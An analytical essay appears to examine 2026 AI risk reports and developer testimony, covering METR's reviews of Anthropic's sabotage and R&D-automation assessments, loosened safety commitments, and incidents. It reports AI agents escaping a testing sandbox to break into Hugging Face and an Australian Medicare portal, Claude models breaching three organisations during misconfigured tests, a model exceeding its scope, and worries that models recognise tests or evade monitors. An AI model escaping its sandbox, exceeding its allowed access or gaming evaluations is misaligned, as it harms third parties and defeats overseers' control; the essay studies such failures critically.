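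The first answer suited Anthropic, and the company seems to have looked harder only because an outsider asked. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but a busy employee answering a long questionnaire could make the same mistake on any question. Anthropic then found the unwelcome evidence itself and acted on it. This is easier to interpret, because a company bent on deception would have had little reason to do so.

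### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR saw another internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed with the rating but raised two major objections.

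The first was that Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour mainly in artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic also relied on experience with its previous model, Opus 4.5, arguing that Opus 4.6 was similar enough that dangerous new goals were very unlikely. METR, which had private information about how training had changed between the two, thought the changes were large enough that Opus 4.5's good record was not strong reassurance. Readers of the public report could see that the inference from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was important but could not check it.

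One of Anthropic's published errors made its model look more dangerous. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

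METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR published separate reviews of the two versions. It recommends the earlier one, which shows what Anthropic wrote before seeing METR's criticisms. The second review cut the number of issues from 23 to 15 and lists those it removed. Most of these called for clearer writing or an extra step in an argument, such as saying which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The doubts about artificial tests remained, as expected, since six days is too short to run a good set of new experiments.

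However, METR had also objected to a sentence about the staff survey. Anthropic could have corrected that sentence in a few minutes, but METR repeated the objection in its review of the revised report.

### The survey of 16 employees

In the sentence METR objected to, Anthropic said that none of the 16 survey participants believed better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey was the main evidence that the model could not do research by itself, because Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy.

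The system card for Opus 4.6 gave a fuller account. Three participants had at first said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported the result as none out of 16.

METR looked at the survey more closely when it reviewed a separate part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. There Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic provided the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR found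 several problems:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- The survey told participants that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.
- One of those five people never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no".

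The first problem is probably the most damaging. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at one in 1,000, so it can't show that the risk is very low.

The selective follow-up is the clearest case in these reviews of a firm checking unwelcome answers more carefully than welcome ones. An invented survey of 100 employees, 30 of whom believe a threshold has been met, shows the effect. If one in ten people on each side ticks the wrong box, the survey records 34 worried answers, 27 real and seven mistaken. The company questions those 34 people and corrects the seven mistakes, but it has no reason to question the three worried people who ticked "unlikely" by accident. Its final count is therefore 27 instead of 30, even though everyone involved was honest.

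In the real survey, the follow-up removed every worried answer, a much larger change. METR saw no reason to expect that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also thought employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

The missing answer shows how an outside reviewer can repeat a firm's mistake. In March, METR wrote that all five employees had changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only through further correspondence with Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the question asked about only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Both corrections make the published result slightly less reassuring.

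METR had another objection to the inference Anthropic drew from the survey. Even if no model can replace a researcher, models could still speed up research dramatically, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had therefore ruled out only the most extreme version of the danger.

### Evidence that arrived after release

According to METR's summary of its original review, the survey showed little. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests had since shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR had also said in the March review that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

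This later evidence helps someone deciding whether to worry about Opus 4.6 now, but it can't justify Anthropic's original judgement, because Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model. A release can turn out to be safe even if the developer overestimated how much its evidence showed at the time.

Months without a reported case are also stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Six weeks without a rare catastrophe are almost no evidence of safety, since even a model with a 5% chance per year of causing one would very probably not do so in that time. An ability to automate research is harder to miss, because many customers would be trying to use it. If there is a 70% chance that someone would demonstrate that ability within three months, then three months without a demonstration is 30% likely if the ability exists and nearly certain if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio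 is about 3.3 in favour of Anthropic's claim, which is useful but not decisive evidence.

### The report on four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR gathered evidence and reached its own view rather than looking for gaps in a developer's argument. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models themselves. It studied the models' abilities and behaviour and how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun operating on a small scale without human knowledge.

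That is compatible with "very low but not negligible", though it sounds more alarming. It concerns whether something could start, while the lower estimate concerns whether it would contribute to a catastrophe. A building inspector can say that a fire could plausibly start in the kitchen and that the building is very unlikely to burn down.

The difference in emphasis may still matter. A reviewer who starts from a developer's report mostly asks the developer's questions, in the developer's order, and may accept a poor framing of the problem. METR had more freedom to choose its questions in the four-company study, but the result is harder to use as a check on what any developer has said about itself, because METR was not testing a particular written claim.

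METR describes its Frontier Risk Report as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. This may be true, but METR is judging its own work, so the claim warrants the same caution as a developer's self-assessment.

### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more elaborate than the earlier ones. Its section on misbehaving models breaks the argument into eight main claims and discusses limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had pressed that point in both of its sabotage reviews.

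Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarised the reviewers as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that risk is low, which is similar to what METR had said twice before.

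METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

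METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The decision was close. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, just below the threshold. If the threshold counts every source of acceleration, Anthropic had reached it by October. The estimate is for October, whereas Anthropic's statement was about models from July, when AI was probably contributing less. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

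So Anthropic's August judgement was defensible, but it was also the more convenient one for Anthropic. Reasonable choices could lead to either answer, and a modest bias would affect this kind of decision, though one case can't show whether it did. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

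Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the November review, says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its reasons for them, much as readers of the August report had to trust Anthropic. METR did, however, have less to gain from a reassuring answer.

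### Employees and models as raters

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found through informal polls and interviews that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's benchmark scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before.

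Both figures could be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR said in its May review that its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of such self-reports.

If the employees exaggerated, their error made AI look more powerful and so, on this question, more dangerous. The answers in the survey of 16 employees probably erred in the other direction. Staff opinion is therefore not consistently biased towards reassurance. It depends a good deal on whether staff are asked how much AI helps them or whether it has crossed the line that would oblige the company to act.

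Anthropic has also used its own models as raters. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

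Some rating errors can't explain such a large rise. A rater that makes the same mistakes every month can distort the level of an index but should not create much of a trend. For example, if the rater had wrongly graded 10% of ordinary tasks as AL4, the February figure could not have been below 1%. The trend would be less reliable if a newer model graded the August tasks more generously. Anthropic could test this by having one model grade both months' tasks and having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's grades.

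It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would benefit more from a figure that is too high or one that is too low. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports the company's warnings about the speed of AI progress, while a low one suggests that its safety threshold is still some way off. This makes the index less suspect than a figure the company would want to skew in only one direction, but it doesn't make the index more accurate.

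Using raters from the same model family is a bigger problem when the question is whether a model is trustworthy. Opus 4.5 did much of the grading in some of the tests behind the Opus 4.6 report. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews, with people checking the results, so that one model's blind spot would not decide the outcome.

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. A trustworthy Claude would probably endorse a sound assessment, but an untrustworthy one would also have a reason to endorse it. Claude's approval is about equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Its criticisms could be more useful, because people can check them without trusting Claude.

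### Sorting the criticisms

METR listed its criticisms individually in the three reviews it published by May 2026. The table sorts them by the kind of claim they concern and by the effect of accepting them. "Raises risk" means that accepting the criticism would weaken the case for low risk. "Could go either way" mostly covers requests to explain, state or measure something better. The counts for the Opus 4.6 and automated research reviews cover the reports as METR first assessed them, but for the pilot METR published only the issues that remained after Anthropic's revisions.

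| Review | Issues | Measurement | Inference | Adequacy | Raises risk | Lowers risk | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 report | 23 | 4 | 19 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Automated research | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 44 | 12 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 16 |

Another reader would put a few issues in different columns. For example, the test with methodological problems is in the last column because METR thought extra training could raise the model's score, while correcting the experiment would lower it. But under any reasonable sorting, few criticisms would simply lower the estimated risk.

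Almost three-quarters of the issues concern inferences, partly because risk reports consist mostly of inferences. Eight of the 12 measurement issues concern the survey of 16 employees, which measured their opinions. METR raised few objections to Anthropic's ordinary test scores.

None of the issues concerns adequacy because METR was judging whether the risk was very low, not whether the people who would bear it should accept it. METR also didn't put a number on "very low" in its reviews. If Anthropic meant one in 100,000 and METR meant one in 1,000, they could both call the risk very low even though their figures differed by a factor of 100. METR's agreement therefore gives some support to Anthropic's inference but none to its decision that the remaining risk was worth taking.

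### Why the one-sided count is weak evidence

All 28 criticisms with a clear direction would weaken the case for low risk. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be about one in 270 million. Anthropic might have leaned heavily towards reassurance.

Anthropic was arguing that the risk was low, and METR's job was to find the weak points in that argument. Such weak points nearly always make the risk look higher, so METR's criticisms were likely to point that way from the start. If Anthropic had been arguing that its models were too dangerous to release, a good reviewer's criticisms would mostly have made the risk look lower.

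A reviewer who looks harder for one kind of error will find more of it. Suppose a report contains 10 errors that understate the risk and 10 that overstate it, and the reviewer finds 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. The review will list eight understatements and one overstatement, even though the report is unbiased. If a badly biased report had 15 understatements and five overstatements, the same reviewer would list 12 understatements and perhaps one overstatement. Both reports would look biased, so a reader would struggle to tell which one really was.

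The 44 issues also amount to far fewer than 44 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from one reviewer and one company, and two of the three reviews concern the same model and draw on the same survey. Three of the eight significant issues in the Opus 4.6 review rest on the same doubt about whether Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough, so all three fail if METR is wrong about that.

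Selection could also make Anthropic's reports look better than the industry's. A developer that invites reviewers probably has more confidence in its reasoning than one that does not, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first reviews. The power to request an outside review also does not guarantee one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

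The individual episodes are more informative than their number. Selective follow-up with worried employees is a recognised sign of motivated bias, whatever the reviewer was looking for. Anthropic revised its answer about training pressure and privately admitted that a test score was probably too alarming, which suggests that it corrects mistakes when someone asks, whether they understate or overstate the risk. But Anthropic's staff and METR happened to discover these three episodes, which don't show how many other mistakes nobody asked about.

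A count of errors would be better evidence if the reviewer searched equally hard for overstatements and understatements of risk. METR could, for example, assign one team to argue for each kind of error, with the same access and time. It could also apply the same method to a risk assessment by a university or government laboratory with no product to sell. If the criticisms of that assessment were equally one-sided, the pattern in Anthropic's reports would reflect the review process more than Anthropic's judgement.

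## AI developers' testimony, changed commitments and incidents

Most people will never read a risk report, so they learn about an AI developer's safeguards from its published promises, its executives' speeches and its accounts of what went wrong. Reviewers with private access seldom check these statements before a firm makes them. Outsiders can sometimes check them later, when a promise becomes hard to keep or a safeguard fails. Both happened several times in 2026.

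### Promises that became expensive to keep

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

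The change suits Anthropic, and Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted it. In July 2024, they argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that held back returns. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation someone thinks of afterwards. But a company would also have dropped the promise if it sincerely believed that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, so the prediction doesn't show which motive led Anthropic to drop it.

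The change may also have led Anthropic to measure its models more honestly, by easing the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described. Suppose crossing a threshold would have cost the company $2 billion under the old policy and would cost $50 million under the new one. Staff now have much less incentive to conclude that a model falls just short, so their conclusion is more credible, but finding that a model has crossed the threshold no longer obliges the company to pause. Whether the public is better off depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, which outsiders can't know.

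Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but just before the law took effect it also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as the document it would be legally bound to follow. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. The scaling policy's detailed promises are therefore not legally binding. Many lawyers would advise a client to keep the two documents separate, and without the framework Anthropic might have cut the detail from the scaling policy. Still, Anthropic chose vaguer wording for the commitments it could soon be fined for breaking.

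OpenAI kept its rule but interpreted it narrowly. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating meant the company had to have safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, considered the wording clear.

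Rule-writers seldom foresee every case, so OpenAI may have found the wording unclear in good faith. But the narrow reading came up when a model first met the condition, which gives readers reason to suspect self-interest. They would have had less reason if OpenAI had published that reading a year earlier, before it knew which models would benefit.

Google's dispute was about when a model is new enough to need new tests. On February 12, 2026, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations confirming that the mode was safe to launch. A week after the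 update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. Google could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the further evaluations.

xAI's rule was unusually clear. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. One score just inside a limit is not a cluster, and on a test of 1,000 questions chance alone could move it by a point or two. The exemption for coding models is stronger evidence of motive, because xAI seems to have brought it up only when it needed it.

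All these cases favour the firms, but the Midas Project collects violations, so it would have little reason to record a firm that tightened a rule. Firms have both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework.

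Anthropic's May 2025 revision best fits the worry about moving thresholds. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, the company narrowed the range of insider theft those protections had to withstand. The timing could be innocent, because engineers often discover that a requirement is unclear only when they have to implement it. If that is the whole explanation, late clarifications should sometimes make the requirements stricter.

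### OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents (models working through a task on their own) got out of the sandbox and over several days broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests.

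Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so the next day. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", although that isolation had just failed. It said it had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity.

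According to the August account, which was less flattering, in late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI dealt with a related security problem and resumed testing.

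The July account made OpenAI look better by leaving out the earlier warnings, but its writers may not have known about them. They wrote it two days after the alert that led to the discovery, and labelled their findings preliminary. OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the problem in early July had not understood the significance of what other staff had seen. An organisation can publish a flattering account without anyone hiding anything, if bad news is slow to reach the people who write it.

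The decision of June 27 is also hard to classify. Motivated bias is possible, because stopping the test would have caused a delay. But security staff see many harmless alerts, and an honest team will sometimes misjudge one. It would help to know how often OpenAI's staff stop a test after an alert. If they usually do, this was probably an ordinary mistake, but if they almost never do, the alerts provided little protection.

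OpenAI's account of the incident's scale also changed. On July 28 it reported that agents had used accounts on four other services during it, and that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. In August METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents.

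The repeated upward revisions prove little here, although revisions that keep going one way are usually a reason for suspicion, because a count of known victims can only rise as investigators search more records. An honest firm can still warn readers that it expects to find more. For example, a firm that has found four affected accounts in 5% of its records should say that the total will be about 80 if the rest are similar. OpenAI's July update gave the number found so far but no estimate of the total.

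Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends OpenAI's changes to its claims because the company dated them instead of making them silently. The dating is a good reason to think OpenAI was not trying to hide what it first said, but a firm can date every correction and still begin with accounts that are too favourable.

The change most damaging to OpenAI was in its explanation of the cause. In July it described models "hyperfocused" on solving a test. In August it wrote that its own training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach, which may have made the model more likely to repeat that behaviour. A developer can blame a faulty sandbox on another company's software, but it can't blame another company for how it trained its own model.

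OpenAI published a short post for the public and a long technical report on the same day, and there is little sign that it reassured one audience more than the other. The technical report, as quoted by Axios, says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public post says they "should have", which is, if anything, slightly more critical of the company.

In the August post, OpenAI also gave new reassurances, which need the same scrutiny as the old ones. It wrote that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one.

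OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That may not be enough when many agents run at once. If an agent had a 10% chance of breaking out without these protections, a 100-fold reduction would lower it to 0.1%. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one broke out would still be about 70%.

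### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the Medicare portal

In late July, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The company had evidently believed that the tests could not reach real targets. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic acknowledged the models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on its public versions.

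Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing breaches that it could have tried to keep quiet. The disclosure also did it less harm than it would have a month earlier, because OpenAI had just admitted something worse and the public had begun to see such breaches as a problem for the whole industry. Anthropic may have disclosed the breaches when it did for that reason, or because OpenAI's failure had shown it what to look for in its own records.

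Both companies' incidents revealed the same gap in their self-assessments. Developers publish test results mainly to show that a model is safe to release with its safeguards on, but these models caused damage during testing, when the safeguards were off. A system card can therefore report every measurement accurately and still leave out the main danger. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where a model had been used.

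OpenAI knew about its breach of an Australian government website before the government did. On June 18, an unreleased model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it e-mailed a publicly available address. The delay was therefore between 10 and 40 days. OpenAI had written on July 28 that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

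Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes a second explanation, that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations can be true, since the first is about the timing of OpenAI's message and the second is about who received it.

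A firm that wanted to hide the breach would probably not have sent the e-mail. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of a developer reporting a failure it might have kept secret. But waiting for more facts was also convenient for OpenAI, and the agency couldn't check its systems for damage until it knew something had happened.

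OpenAI says it now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened, and some evidence supports this. When one of its agents breached a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company alerted the state government within 48 hours. Reporting quickly is easier while politicians are watching, so later incidents will be a better test.

### What executives told governments

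On September 23, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI: "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. These warnings were about AI in general and did the developers little harm, and both men also told the council how much good the technology could do.

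Amodei made the council a more specific promise. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that every technology Anthropic releases is actually safe. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from its written policy because competitors would not wait. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can drop a fixed rule about when to pause and still intend to slow down when it sees a reason. But Amodei's promise sounded unconditional, whereas the policy that sets out Anthropic's actual procedures is conditional.

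It is also almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has broken the promise. Amodei gave no measure of "safe", so Anthropic decides whether it has slowed down enough. The promise covers only what the company releases, so Anthropic could have kept it and still broken into three organisations during testing.

Altman argued that developers were not trapped in a race. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports him as saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. OpenAI's training pause that summer supports his claim about the past. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also addressed the council, went further and called the race "the product of choices" by the companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, the companies help to create the problem that Kaplan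 cited as the reason for dropping Anthropic's promise.

While the council was meeting to hear these speeches, Australia's prime minister told reporters about the breach of a government website, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Three days earlier, according to OpenAI, another OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI disclosed this a few days after Altman spoke, and paused training again. A few days is a reasonable time to investigate, but diplomats deciding how far to trust developers' safeguards would have learned more from that incident than from a warning about the future of humanity.

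In an interview with Axios (2026) three weeks before the UN meeting, Altman played down how much people should read into the Hugging Face incident alone. He argued for caution because of the speed of progress and because models were "getting superhuman" in many of their capabilities, reasons that also advertised OpenAI's product. OpenAI's written account the week before the interview also urged caution, but it called the incident a "warning shot" and listed the company's own mistakes.

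Altman declined to appear at two hearings where legislators wanted to question him about the breaches. One was a US Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The other was in Sydney. Altman may have wanted to avoid hard questions, but he may also have thought a colleague knew the details better, and OpenAI did send a senior colleague to Australia. At the Senate hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

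Hawley had already complained in a letter to Altman that OpenAI "redacted many important details" and was "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both claims can be true, as the report contained many embarrassing facts, but a reader can't tell whether the missing ones would have helped attackers or embarrassed the company further.

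Anthropic gave an unusually careful reassurance when it testified in Sydney. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. He did not claim that no breach had happened, and an outsider could in principle repeat the search he described.

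How much this should reassure Australians depends on how likely the search was to find a breach. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Claude had breached an Australian government site. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 1% if the search detects 90% of such breaches, but only to about 7% if it detects 30%. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records of OpenAI's agents "super, super unreliable". Anthropic could make Orr's statement more useful by planting invented breaches in its records and reporting how many the search finds.

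### Admissions and pauses that cost something

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, which looks like the strongest admission of the year, was only partly against the company's interest. On September 1, 2026, despite the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. The rating obliged OpenAI to pay for more safeguards, but customers could also read it as a sign that Astra was exceptionally capable. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after the announcement, with access to its full hacking ability limited to a small group of testers.

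OpenAI's decision about the next model is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. A model that exceeds its instructions has no promotional value, and OpenAI gave up the revenue from the release. The decision also shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. A critic could reply that releasing an unreliable model would have been bad business anyway, especially for a company already under investigation.

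The training pauses cost money too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost". Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses were fairly short. OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run on August 28, two days after describing it in a post.

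An action taken after a public failure is weaker evidence of caution than the same action taken beforehand, because by then not acting also costs the firm money. If pausing costs a firm $100 million, but carrying on would probably cost it $150 million in lost customers and legal trouble, pausing is also the cheaper choice. OpenAI faced questions from senators, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and, by the end of September, a lawsuit that it called "completely without merit". But legal trouble also makes candour riskier, since anything a firm admits may help the people suing it. OpenAI's pauses may therefore be weaker evidence of its caution than they seem, while its admission about its own training deserves more weight.

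### What capture-driven testimony would look like

If developers used testimony to shape regulation in their own interests, that testimony should have some recognisable features. The table lists eight and compares each with the public record of 2026.

| Feature | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI in general, but reassurance about the firm's own products | The UN speeches fit; Kwon's apology and OpenAI's August report do not | Partly shown |
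| Public statements more reassuring than documents written for experts | Amodei's promise went beyond Anthropic's written policy; OpenAI's August post was as critical as its technical report | Partly shown |
| Commitments loosened when they begin to cost money | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause; OpenAI and xAI read their rules narrowly | Shown |
| Failures admitted only when others could expose them | Hugging Face reported its breach first; OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, which might have stayed hidden | Mixed |
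| No action that reduces the firm's own revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training; OpenAI shelved a model | Lacking |
| Officials repeating the firm's view of its own safeguards | Senators and Australian politicians attacked OpenAI's conduct | Mostly lacking |
| Support only for rules that leave the judgement with the firm | OpenAI asked for independent assessments, but the details would matter | Cannot settle |
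| Public reassurance that executives privately doubt | Only a few internal records are public | Cannot settle |

The loosened commitments are the critics' best evidence, but they suggest bias or competitive pressure more than regulatory capture. Anthropic didn't need any official's approval to change its policy, nor did OpenAI to reinterpret its own.

The evidence on officials is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that governments could not ignore the developers "because they are right". But he was accepting their warnings, and he concluded that governments could not leave safety to them. At the same meeting, the US government rejected new global rules although both chief executives had just asked for safeguards, which would be surprising if developers controlled policy through their public statements.

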